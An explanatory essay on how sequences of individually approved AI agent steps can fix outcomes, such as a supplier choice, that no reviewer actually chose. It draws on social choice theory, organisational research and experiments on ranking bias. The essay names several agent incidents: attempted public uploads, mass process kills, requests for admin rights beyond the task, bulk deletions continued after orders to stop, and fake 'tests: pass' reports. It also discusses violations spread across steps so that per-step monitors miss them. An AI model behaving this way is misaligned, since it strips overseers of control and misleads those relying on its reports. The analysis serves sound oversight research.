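# How chains of individually approved AI agent steps add up to decisions nobody made

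## What it means for approved steps to settle an outcome

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for material, sorting it, writing drafts, sending messages and changing records. Organisations often have a person or an automated checker approve an agent's actions before they take effect. Each approval typically covers one action, but the outcome, such as a signed contract or a refused claim, comes from all the actions together. An outcome is settled once the remaining actions and reviews are very unlikely to change it. This can happen early in a task, when every approval so far has been sensible and no person has chosen the outcome.

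### Agents, steps, trajectories and reviews

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines AI agents as systems with some autonomy that perceive their surroundings, act on them, and use tools where a goal requires it. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide longer work among themselves. The difference matters little for approval, because a series of steps can settle an outcome whether one agent takes them all or several agents share them.

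A step is one action by an agent, such as a search, a ranking, a draft or a call to an outside tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. The language model chooses each step as it goes instead of following a sequence written beforehand, so the same agent may take different steps on the same task another day, and it may take a handful of steps or thousands. Whatever an early step returns becomes part of the input to later ones.

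The trajectory is the full sequence of steps, including what each one returned. The final effect is the change in the world at the end of that sequence. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A review is any check that can stop or change what an agent does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has offered several kinds. It can ask the user to approve a single command or a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third kind, in which an automated classifier checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. These criteria don't cover a search that happens to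 miss a good supplier.

### How each step narrows the next

Suppose an agent has to recommend something. Retrieval comes first, and anything the search misses is absent from every later step unless one of them searches again. Ranking puts the results in order, and often only the top few go forward. Drafting turns those into an argument, using some reasons and leaving others in the log. Framing sets the headline, the order of the points, and the question the reader has to answer, which may be "approve this award?" when it could have been "which of these two?"

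Later steps mostly can't restore options that earlier steps removed. A ranking can't include a supplier that the search missed, and a fair summary of a lopsided list is still lopsided. Reviews have the same limit. Someone who checks the ranking asks whether the order makes sense for the suppliers on the list, so a sensible ordering of a thin list passes. The final reader could go back to the original bids, but that would take the time the agent was supposed to save.

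Procurement software already does much of the work of choosing suppliers. SAP announced an agent for Ariba, its purchasing suite, that compares supplier bids, including total cost, and recommends to buyers which to accept. The rebuilt suite is now available, and SAP lists bid analysis among its early capabilities. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, has an agent weigh suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and price, then draft purchase orders for a person to review and approve. Procurement staff used to put considerable effort into weighing suppliers, but in this design the person gets involved after the agent has drafted an order.

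Longer chains are at the research stage. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) simulated 200 specialist agents across seven business areas, including procurement. Its complex scenarios used five to ten agents, some of which needed information that an earlier agent had found. The study scored whether the right agents ran in the right order and whether the final answer contained the expected content, but not how far an early agent's selection determined a later agent's answer.

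### The supplier example

In a hypothetical case, a company needs packaging and can buy it from supplier A, which is cheaper, or supplier B, which delivers more reliably. An agent prepares the recommendation in four steps, and at each step it can take either of two options that a competent buyer could defend.

| Step | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Search the company's past purchases, where A has the fuller record | Search current market offers, where B has the fuller record |
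| Ranking | Sort by total cost | Sort by delivery record |
| Drafting | Argue from price, with delivery as a caveat | Argue from delivery, with price as a caveat |
| Framing | Present the purchase as a saving | Present the purchase as protection against shortages |

Suppose the two options at each step are equally likely and the steps are independent. The agent enters the recommended name last, choosing A if at least three of the four steps took their first option and B otherwise. The signatory accepts the recommendation.

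Four steps with two options each make sixteen possible paths. One path takes the first option all four times, and four paths take it exactly three times. A is therefore the outcome on 5 of the 16 paths, or about 31 per cent, so before the agent starts, B is more than twice as likely as A.

In the actual run, the agent takes the first option at every step, and A gets the contract. A reviewer rightly approves each step because each is reasonable. If any one of the four steps were reversed and the others left alone, three first options would remain and A would still win. No single approval therefore changed the outcome, although after the third step the fourth could no longer affect it. How to divide the credit among the steps is a separate problem with its own methods.

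One reviewer judged whether past purchases were a sensible place to look, another whether total cost was a sensible way to sort, and so on down to the signatory, who judged whether a clear and well-supported memo deserved a signature. Nobody compared A with B, which would have meant asking whether the company would rather save money or avoid running out of boxes.

Real cases differ from the example in two important ways. Signatories sometimes refuse, and steps are not independent. Because early output becomes context for later steps, an agent that has sorted by cost will probably base its later arguments on cost too. Four matching choices, all first options or all second, would then turn up far more often than the one run in eight that independence implies.

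The packaging case also differs from a task in which the agent lacks a fact. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets such a task, also about choosing a supplier for a purchase order. The agent needs the buyer's requirement, which it can look for in the documents or ask the buyer about. The documents include decoys, such as a supplier's own suggestion to allow 13 days for delivery. An agent that asks at the right moment gets the answer and can then compute the cheapest choice. In the packaging case, the agent already has everything it needs to produce a good memo, so a habit of asking about missing facts would not prompt it to ask which consideration should take priority.

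### Holding the authority without making the choice

Tony Bader, co-founder of Innovative Solutions, named the general worry in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (September 2026). Bader's examples are a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score, and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but the ranking, the summary and the default option have already determined much of it. Bader argues that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Bader therefore recommends that companies record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, and give staff the evidence, the alternatives and a workable way to disagree.

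In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and studies how different people in a firm can hold each. Bader's article applies the same idea to software. It is an opinion piece, and its figures measure how many firms use AI, so they don't show how often a ranking changes what a director signs.

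Bader's director also deals with the machine only once, at the end. The supplier example adds reviews throughout, but these do not help because each covers only its own step. Kida Chung-Ta Huang, a researcher at Harvard, writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) that a record may show "forty-seven green lights" and nothing about where they lead. Huang argues that users authorise tasks while agents work through individual operations, and the harm occurs at the level of outcomes.

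*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a stricter concept. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means being able, in the time available, to reconstruct what went into the decision, what happened to it along the way and how it could go wrong. The paper attributes the vacuum to agents producing decisions faster than people can check them. A signatory who receives a hundred memos a day and has no access to the bids fits this description. But the packaging case can happen without overload. Its signatory might have the capacity, with a free afternoon and easy access to the full log, and still sign a good memo without comparing the suppliers.

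### Failures that look similar

An agent can cause trouble with a single bad step. Anthropic reports three such steps that its classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs in progress. In the third, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing sought a role with full administrative control. A reasonably careful reviewer could see the problem in each of these steps by looking at that step alone. The deletion of 1,206 executive records by an investor's Replit coding agent was also one identifiable act, although Huang treats the case as an accumulation of unchallenged operations. Stopping that act would have saved the records,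 whereas stopping any one step in the supplier example would not prevent the outcome.

Violations spread over several steps are closer to the supplier A case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations, which are evident from the proposed action alone, from cumulative ones, which show only when a reviewer relates the action to earlier events. In its example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all in order, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction. Kaptein and colleagues give a similar example, in which a database read is followed by an external email. Both cases break a rule, so a monitor with access to the rule and the history can in principle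 catch the breach. The choice of supplier A breaks no written rule. *The Troy Moment* (2026) comes nearer to that case. It suggests, as a forecast from its experiments rather than a result, that agents in richer settings may produce consequential behaviour through individually plausible actions, with no identifiable decision to violate anything.

Disobedience is a different problem. Huang recounts how a researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort through her email, with the instruction to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It continued despite her commands to stop, until she killed the process. The purchasing agent, by contrast, follows every order it receives, has no hidden aim, and would pass an audit of its obedience.

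A reviewer might instead read both bids, decide that the saving is worth the risk of late deliveries, and sign for A. The contract would be the same, and the paperwork might be too, because, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, an approval based on inspection and one based on a reassuring signal leave identical records. But this reviewer chose A, and anyone who thinks the choice foolish knows whom to challenge.

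### The objection from delegation

People who delegate work expect the other party to settle details. A director who wanted to choose the search terms, the sorting rule and the memo's opening sentence would have no use for an agent or an assistant. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. They list overload and urgency among the things that determine how much real authority subordinates have, and both are common in busy offices. On this view, the supplier example shows ordinary delegation working well, since someone competent did the preparatory work and the boss approved it.

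For most purchases, that is a complete answer. If the order is for paper clips, nobody needs to compare A with B, and requiring the comparison would waste time.

An outcome is more than an answer when it meets three conditions. It has to be consequential, meaning that getting it wrong would do someone serious harm or be hard to undo. It has to be contestable, meaning that informed people could reasonably want a different result. And it has to differ from what the delegator thought they were handing over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, offers measures for the first two conditions. It sorts tasks by criticality and reversibility, which apply to the first, and by subjectivity, or how far success depends on preference rather than fact, which applies to the second. It also insists that delegation passes on authority and responsibility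 along with the work, which bears on the third. A packaging director who asks for "a recommendation" may believe they have handed over only the legwork, when the agent is also deciding whether price matters more than security of supply.

A human assistant who had worked in the department for a year might well have noticed, because they would know that the director lost a week's sales to a late delivery last winter, and would have checked with the director before writing the memo. Duet (2026) argues in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that agents lack such implicit constraints, so organisations must supply the boundaries from outside. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without further thought. Each of the four purchasing steps falls well within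 that range.

Huang argues instead that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted a licence rather than delegated a task. That seems too strict. A director who says "pick either, I don't mind" and means it has knowingly handed over the choice without specifying any outcome. The appeal to delegation fails when the choice the director handed over differs from the one they believed they were handing over.

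### Where approval can attach

Step approval permits one proposed step at a time. Under trajectory approval, permission depends on the whole planned or completed sequence. Effect approval applies to the resulting change in the world, whatever steps led to it.

Evidence can partly settle which of these would have put A and B side by side in front of someone, and with what drawbacks. Political scientists and organisation theorists were explaining outcomes that nobody chose long before AI agents existed. Researchers have since altered searches, rankings, drafts and framings one at a time to measure how much the final choice changes, and others have studied what reviewers catch when they approve commands, plans or finished work. Records from two government programmes, one that cancelled grants and one that handles asylum claims, are detailed enough to trace the steps. Researchers can also rerun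 an agent from a chosen step to find where its result became fixed, and they have trained models on rewards for single steps or for final results. Courts have had to rule on when a preparatory score counts as the decision itself.

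## Theory: how reasonable parts produce an outcome nobody chose

Researchers in law, economics and public administration have described several ways sensible partial judgements can add up to a result that nobody picked. Sometimes people have a view of the final options that the procedure doesn't take into account, and sometimes nobody asks them about those options. These accounts predate AI agents, but most include conditions that one can check for in a chain of agent steps.

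### A majority for each premise and against the conclusion

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's behaviour broke it. Three judges see the case like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
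|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court votes on the two premises and then draws the conclusion that follows, the defendant is liable. If it votes only on liability, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on all three questions, it accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

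In another of their examples, three employees who own a company together consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safeguard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the safeguard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so every point passes two votes to one, yet all three oppose the sacrifice. If the company decides by the votes on the separate points, it adopts a measure that every member rejects.

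A checklist approval process can produce the same result. Suppose an agent's purchase goes through once a majority of three reviewers agrees, in separate votes, that the price is fair, the quality is adequate and the delivery terms are acceptable. If each reviewer doubts a different one of these, as the employees did, all three votes pass and the company places an order that each reviewer would have refused.

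Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can work for any combination of rational individual views, give every person equal weight, treat every proposition by the same rule, and always produce group views that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. Consistent means the group never accepts both, and deductively closed means it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

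The court's votes prove this for three people. Three statements have two supporters each: "there was a contract", "there was a breach", and "there was not both a contract and a breach". A procedure that treats people and propositions equally must therefore accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the procedure accepts none, then by completeness it must accept that there was both a contract and a breach, which implies the two premises it did not accept.

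Groups can avoid inconsistent judgments by giving something up. They can talk until their views line up along a single spectrum, or give one person the authority to resolve conflicts. They can also require a larger majority. With *k* propositions, requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members guarantees consistency but leaves some questions unanswered. The court has three propositions, so more than two thirds of its three judges, meaning all of them, would have to agree. Or a group can decide in advance which questions count as premises and let the other answers follow from them. List and Pettit warn that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise, and that people will disagree about which ones to treat that way. The designer of an agent's approval prompts makes that choice for everyone else by asking for approval of the search and the ranking and letting the choice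 of supplier follow from them.

The theorem covers logically connected judgements. It applies well to eligibility rules, where meeting every criterion commits an office to paying a claim. It applies less directly to the supplier example, because approving a search of past purchases doesn't logically commit anyone to supplier A. The steps in that example are connected causally, and their order matters. List and Pettit touch on order with the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When the party considers in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier votes make it harder to refuse.

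### The order of the questions

Whoever controls the order of the questions can sometimes control the answer. Plott and Levine (1978) studied this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* after experiencing it themselves. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to keep, and they had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had narrowed the options to a few hundred, members held strong and conflicting opinions, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

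In the procedure they analysed, members vote between sets of options, so each vote discards a whole set. An invented example shows why the grouping matters. A club's eleven members must choose among an all-fast fleet, an all-trainer fleet and a mixed one.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fast | Mixed | Trainers |
| 3 | Mixed | Fast | Trainers |
| 4 | Trainers | Mixed | Fast |

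The mixed fleet would beat either alternative by seven votes to four in a direct vote. But suppose the chair first asks whether the fleet should be mixed or all of one type, and each member votes for the side that includes their favourite. Eight members vote for one type, which eliminates the mixed fleet, and the fast fleet then beats the trainers by seven to four. If the chair had instead first asked the same members, with the same preferences, whether the club wanted only trainers, seven would have said no, and the mixed fleet would have won the next vote.

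Plott and Levine's own model allows members to follow different voting rules and treats the choice of rule as a matter of probability. After the club's meeting, they ran experiments, which indicated that the club's decision was no accident and that an agenda can influence a committee's choice "within a range of circumstances". They didn't know where that range ends, and they thought their principles needed improvement.

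In the invented club, members could protect themselves by looking ahead. If they foresee that the fast fleet will win the second vote, they can treat the first vote as a choice between mixed and fast, and the four who like trainers will vote for mixed. People who approve an agent's steps one at a time often can't look ahead like this, because when they approve the search, the ranking that follows doesn't exist yet.

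The influence also doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A chair who opens with "mixed or one type?" because it comes first on an old form gets the same result as one who chooses that order to get fast aircraft. Chairs do sometimes choose the order for their own benefit. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy report a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, even when a chair controlled the order. Chairs arranged the agenda to suit themselves and faced little punishment, because they returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did. With agents, the more common concern is an order that someone once set as a default.

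### Policies that build up in an office

Carol Weiss met senior officials who doubted that they made decisions at all. Her paper *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) draws on interviews with 155 people in high positions in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. She and her colleagues Michael Bucuvalas and Laurie Bauman wanted to know how these people used social science research. A trial version of the interview asked what kinds of decisions people made in their jobs, but this caused so much discomfort that the team asked about the main functions of the job instead.

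Even the remaining mention of "reaching decisions on your job" drew objections. One federal official could think of deciding whether to answer letters, then suggested, "Let's leave decisions out and talk about action." More than half of those interviewed described how they used research, but only 7 per cent gave specific uses. Weiss argues that this was partly because a specific answer required them to name a decision, and many didn't believe they had made one.

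Officials tended to think somebody else had made the decisions. Federal officials pointed to Congress, which passed the laws and set the budgets. State officials said they just passed along money that arrived with conditions attached. Local directors thought they were following everyone else's rules. People at the top of an agency often felt they were approving an agreement that offices below them had already negotiated, and that overturning it would do considerable political damage.

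Weiss describes several ways a policy can form in such a setting. In one, a local programme phones a federal agency to ask what to do when more people want to enrol than it has places for, and a staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Programmes in three more cities call in the next few weeks, the staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. Other policies arise as side effects. For example, a state agency short of office space moves to a suburb with poor public transport and ends up with fewer inner-city employees, while its own equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff. Weiss calls this kind of build-up "decision accretion", in which many small acts close off alternatives until a policy exists that nobody remembers choosing.

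The interviews are better evidence of how officials saw their work than of how policies came about. Weiss didn't follow any policy from its first memo to its final effect, and she offers the enrolment calls and the office move as illustrations. She also thought officials underestimated their own influence, since a proposal could disappear for months and come back altered, so someone who says "I don't make decisions" may have made one and lost track of it. *Social Science and Health Services Research* contrasts scholars who see public policy as explicit decisions by identifiable officials with those who see it as an accumulation of scattered actions. Those who look for explicit decisions typically conclude that research has had little influence.

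An agent can keep a better record than an office in the 1970s, since its log may include every search and draft with timestamps. But someone still has to read across many tasks to notice that repeated advice has turned into a policy. An agent that stores its past answers and uses them as guidance could turn improvised advice into a fixed rule in an afternoon.

### Small purchases and many hands

The officials in Weiss's study worked in connected agencies. *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes a similar drift among people who had no dealings with each other. Kahn's best-known example is how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers drove, flew or took the bus when that suited them, and the railway eventually withdrew a service that had been especially dependable in bad weather. No single trip could decide whether the service survived,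 and nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep it.

Closing the line when nobody chose to is a failure only if the assurance of a train is worth more to residents than the line loses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the line loses $15,000 a year and that a thousand residents would each pay $20 a year to know that a train will run when it snows. Keeping the line is then worth $20,000 to them, but the railway sells tickets for journeys, and a resident who drives on a sunny day pays nothing for the assurance of having a train in January. If the residents would pay only $10 each, closing the line is the right result even though nobody voted for it.

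Repeated agent tasks can have the same structure. If a purchasing agent treats each packaging order separately and picks supplier A every time, supplier B may stop holding capacity for the company. When A fails to deliver one winter, B is no longer available. The agent chose a supplier for each order without ever considering whether the company wanted to keep a second one.

When such an outcome is bad, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's policies in many ways, it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, rather than simply blaming whoever is at the top or the whole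 group.

Any test based on individual contribution works poorly for the supplier example. Supplier A would have won even if any single step had gone the other way. If we hold reviewers responsible only when the outcome would have been different without their approval, we therefore clear all of them. That seems wrong, since the approvals together made the outcome possible. It works better to ask what each person should have known. The signatory should perhaps have known that two suppliers were in contention, while the person who checked the search had much less reason to think about it. Thompson's problem of many hands can also arise when someone did choose the outcome. A director who knowingly orders a bad policy through a large department has chosen the outcome, though many people carried it out.

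### When small steps can be corrected

Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that administrators can't list every value and every consequence before they act. They do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and see what happens. Each small change gives them evidence about the next, and their mistakes stay small enough to correct fairly quickly. People who disagree about values may still agree on a particular measure. On this view, the gradual growth of policy that Weiss described can be a sensible way for a government to learn.

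The defence works for many agent tasks too. A company that orders packaging every month under short contracts will notice late deliveries in February and can tell the agent to sort suppliers by delivery record in March. It doesn't need to compare price and reliability in advance, provided that both suppliers are still available and somebody recognises that the sorting rule led to the shortages.

The defence is much weaker within a single run. Lindblom's small steps were safe because each was a policy in operation, and officials could watch its results before changing it again. An agent's search, ranking and draft produce no deliveries, so they give no feedback about late boxes before the contract is signed.

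Correcting one step at a time can also mislead. Suppose a manager in the supplier example suspects the ranking and reverses it. A still wins, so the manager concludes that the ranking was harmless and restores it. Testing each of the other steps this way gives the same false reassurance, even though reversing any two steps together would have selected B. If the manager had left the first correction in place, the second would have selected B, so the mistake is undoing corrections that seem to make no difference.

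The defence fails most clearly when steps remove options. A signed contract may carry a penalty for withdrawal, and a refused claimant may have missed another deadline while waiting. In Kahn's example, the railway is gone by the time residents want it. The size of a step is a poor guide to how easily it can be corrected. A large purchase with a free right of return is easier to correct than a small one that drives the only alternative supplier out of business.

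### More decisions than anyone can check

Correction also needs someone with time to look. Romanchuk and Bondar's account of the responsibility vacuum centers on limited time for review. In their setting, agents write software changes, automated tests run on each change (continuous integration), and a person approves it. The approver has the authority to accept a change but may not have the capacity to understand it.

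They call the rate at which new decisions need approval *G*, and the rate at which a person can properly verify them *H*. If *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can examine every change, so the person with the authority to approve also has the capacity to verify. As *G* grows past *H*, the reviewer has less time for each decision. Once *G* exceeds some multiple of *H*, written τ, the reviewer has too little time to reconstruct what a change does and how it might fail, but continues to approve changes based on signals such as a row of passed tests.

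In an invented example, a reviewer has six hours a day, needs 20 minutes to check a change comfortably, and can't understand anything useful about it in under 10. *H* is then 18 changes a day. The reviewer has 360/*G* minutes for each change, which falls to 10 minutes when *G* is 36. That is twice *H*, so τ is 2. If the agents produce 60 changes a day, each gets six minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar supply no figures of their own. They argue that the conclusion requires only that a threshold exists, since agents can work in parallel and their output can outgrow any fixed human capacity.

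This argument rests on the assumptions that each decision needs its own human approval, that responsibility attaches to that approval, that nobody owns the batch as a whole, and that the organisation prefers speed to depth. Without the last assumption, a stubborn reviewer could check 18 changes properly and leave the other 42 waiting, and no vacuum would arise because the unexamined changes would not take effect. The assumed pressure for speed excludes that reviewer, so the result applies to a particular kind of organisation and is not a general law about people and machines.

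Romanchuk and Bondar also say that verification stops working abruptly once the threshold is crossed. This may be true of a single kind of decision. But real queues mix one-line corrections with redesigned payment systems, and a reviewer with six minutes can understand a one-line correction, so the share of decisions that nobody understands would probably rise gradually.

Their most surprising claim is that extra automated checks widen the gap. A reviewer with limited time will rely on the evidence that is quickest to check, and a passed test takes less time to read than the code. Adding tests therefore reduces direct inspection. Eventually nobody expects reviewers to open the code, even though it remains available, so *H* itself falls. The checks may also provide weaker evidence than they appear to. In one schematic example, a program accepts an agent's report because it contains the text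 "tests: pass", without running any tests.

Checks can also have the opposite effect. Suppose automated tests in the invented office reject half of the 60 daily changes before a person sees them. The reviewer now has 12 minutes for each of the remaining 30, which is back above the floor. Tests that spare the reviewer a tedious manual check could raise *H* as well. Whether more checking widens the gap depends on how much work it removes compared with how much attention it draws away from the code. Part of the answer follows from Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, which counts a glance at test results as no verification at all. The rest is a claim about behaviour, but their paper is conceptual and measures neither τ nor the shift in attention, so a manager can't use it to determine whether 30 changes a day is too many.

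They see three options for an organisation: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or openly give the system authority and accept liability for what it does. Slowing down gives up much of the benefit of automation. Someone responsible for a whole batch might notice more easily than individual approvers that every order has gone to supplier A, but would have to accept responsibility for decisions they had never read.

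### A decision spread across agents

More time wouldn't help a reviewer who couldn't find the decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that this problem arises when several agents divide a task. Older automated systems usually have an identifiable moment of decision. For example, if a fraud detector scores a payment at 0.72 and the threshold for review is 0.75, the payment goes through. An investigator can ask whether the score was right and the threshold sensible.

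In a system with several agents, a coordinating agent splits a goal into sub-tasks and hands them to specialist agents, which may split them again. It then combines their results. Solozobov represents the decision as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a sub-decision with its own inputs, reasoning and output. If an agent retries a step, the new attempt appears as another point. Solozobov calls this spread of a decision across the graph "decision diffusion" and treats it as a case of the many hands problem.

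Such graphs grow quickly. If a coordinator delegates to three agents, each of those to three more, and each of those to another three, the graph has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 points. The records may be scattered across the agents' logs, with no shared label for the decision. They also tend to show what an agent did, such as calling a tool or changing a file, but not why it had permission. That reason may have existed only in a prompt that the system discarded when the task ended.

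Solozobov's remedy is for every agent to record the task it received, the constraints it checked, the sub-tasks it delegated and the output it produced, with identifiers linking each record to the one above it. But a model's stated reason may have played no part in producing its output, so the record needs support from checks outside the model. An outside vendor also might not let its agent produce such records.

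The analysis is untested, and parts of it are too strong. Solozobov holds that without a shared recording scheme, nobody can attribute responsibility in a system of several agents, whatever its size. But complete ordinary logs from two agents would surely give an investigator some useful evidence. Comparing four kinds of decision system, Solozobov scores multi-agent systems zero out of six on evidence that arises without extra recording, but bases the scores on analysis, without testing any deployed systems. The definition also excludes simpler single agents that use tools in a fixed way.

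Better records would not solve the problem in the supplier example, which is that nobody compared the suppliers. A perfect graph of that run would only show an investigator exactly how the agent arrived at A.

### From possibility to frequency

Theory can prove that an outcome nobody chose is possible and identify the conditions that produce it. Such a proof doesn't show how often those conditions hold. Even for the three-judge court, estimates vary widely depending on what one assumes about the judges.

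Suppose each judge accepts each premise with probability *p*, and all these judgements are independent. The dilemma arises only when one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract and another only the breach. They can fill those roles in six ways, so the probability is 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.5, the dilemma occurs in about 9 per cent of cases. If *p* is 0.9, it occurs in about 4 per cent. If the judges always agree, it never occurs. In a very large group of independent judges with *p* at 0.6, it is almost certain, because about 60 per cent accept each premise but only about 36 per cent accept both.

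The theorem holds in all of these cases. For agents, the corresponding unknowns include how strongly a ranking influences the draft that follows and how often the person signing off reconsiders suppliers left off the list. Someone has to measure these by changing a ranking, holding everything else constant, and counting how many choices change, because they can't be derived from the logic of the process.

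## Experiments on retrieval, ranking, drafting and framing

In experiments with job candidates, shop pages, statistical analyses and chatbot conversations, researchers have measured how far a step can move a final choice. The reported shifts range from about 1 percentage point to more than 70, although the studies measure different things.

### People choosing from a list with recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, a participant saw five candidates and had four minutes to pick three for interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate's work history was in the wrong occupation. The researchers matched the four qualified résumés for quality, so participants were in effect deciding which of four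 similar people to leave out.

Everyone did the first round unaided. In later rounds they also saw AI recommendations, which the researchers had simulated so that they favoured one group by a chosen amount. For well-paid, high-status jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations shown | Chance that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
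| Moderate preference for White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderate preference for non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

The researchers modelled the moderate preference for White candidates on the bias they had measured in three real language models. The simulated system favoured White candidates about 74 per cent of the time, averaged over the three racial comparisons, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Participants followed the recommendations slightly less only when these were completely one-sided.

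Participants who called the recommendations poor were still strongly influenced by them. Their chance of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 points when the system recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand moved choices by about 13 points towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

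Because the résumés were evenly matched, participants had little reason to resist the system. A recruiter with one plainly better candidate might well overrule it, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen. It does fit the supplier example, where both options are defensible and a small influence can decide between them.

The unrecommended candidates also stayed on the screen, so Wilson and colleagues measured how strongly a recommendation influences people who can still see the alternatives. If a search misses a candidate, people can't choose that candidate from the results, even if recommendations don't influence them.

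### Agents choosing from a list

Agents respond to the layout of a list as well as its contents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, from staplers to washing machines, they generated 500 pages, randomizing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags. An agent then picked one product for a shopper who had given no particular requirements. Because the positions were random, a preference for one part of the page can't be due to better products appearing there.

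The researchers summarised the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score, *U*, based on its features and position. The chance that the agent picks a product is *e*ᵁ for that product divided by the sum of *e*ᵁ over all eight products. A place in the top row adds a fixed amount, *b*, to the score. If the products differed only in position, the top row would get *e*ᵇ/(1 + *e*ᵇ) of the purchases.

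With no position effect, that share would be 50 per cent. The estimates of *b* were 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4 (a share of 77 per cent), 1.045 for GPT-4.1 (74 per cent) and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (59 per cent). The column also affected the choice, but differently for each model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column. By the same formula, it would pick the top-left product 37 per cent of the time and an identical product at the bottom right 4 per cent of the time.

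In the supplier example, a database that lists companies alphabetically would put A above B. Whoever set that default probably wasn't thinking about packaging, and a reviewer would see nothing odd in an alphabetical list.

An instruction to ignore position didn't significantly reduce its effect in the mock shop. The effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom one. A company that had tested its purchasing agent for position effects would have to repeat the test after each update.

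Clear requirements did help, and the newest models tested almost never made a mistake when the shopper named a budget, a colour or a brand. They did worse when one product was only slightly better than otherwise identical ones. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9 per cent of the time, and errors became rarer as the price gap grew. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

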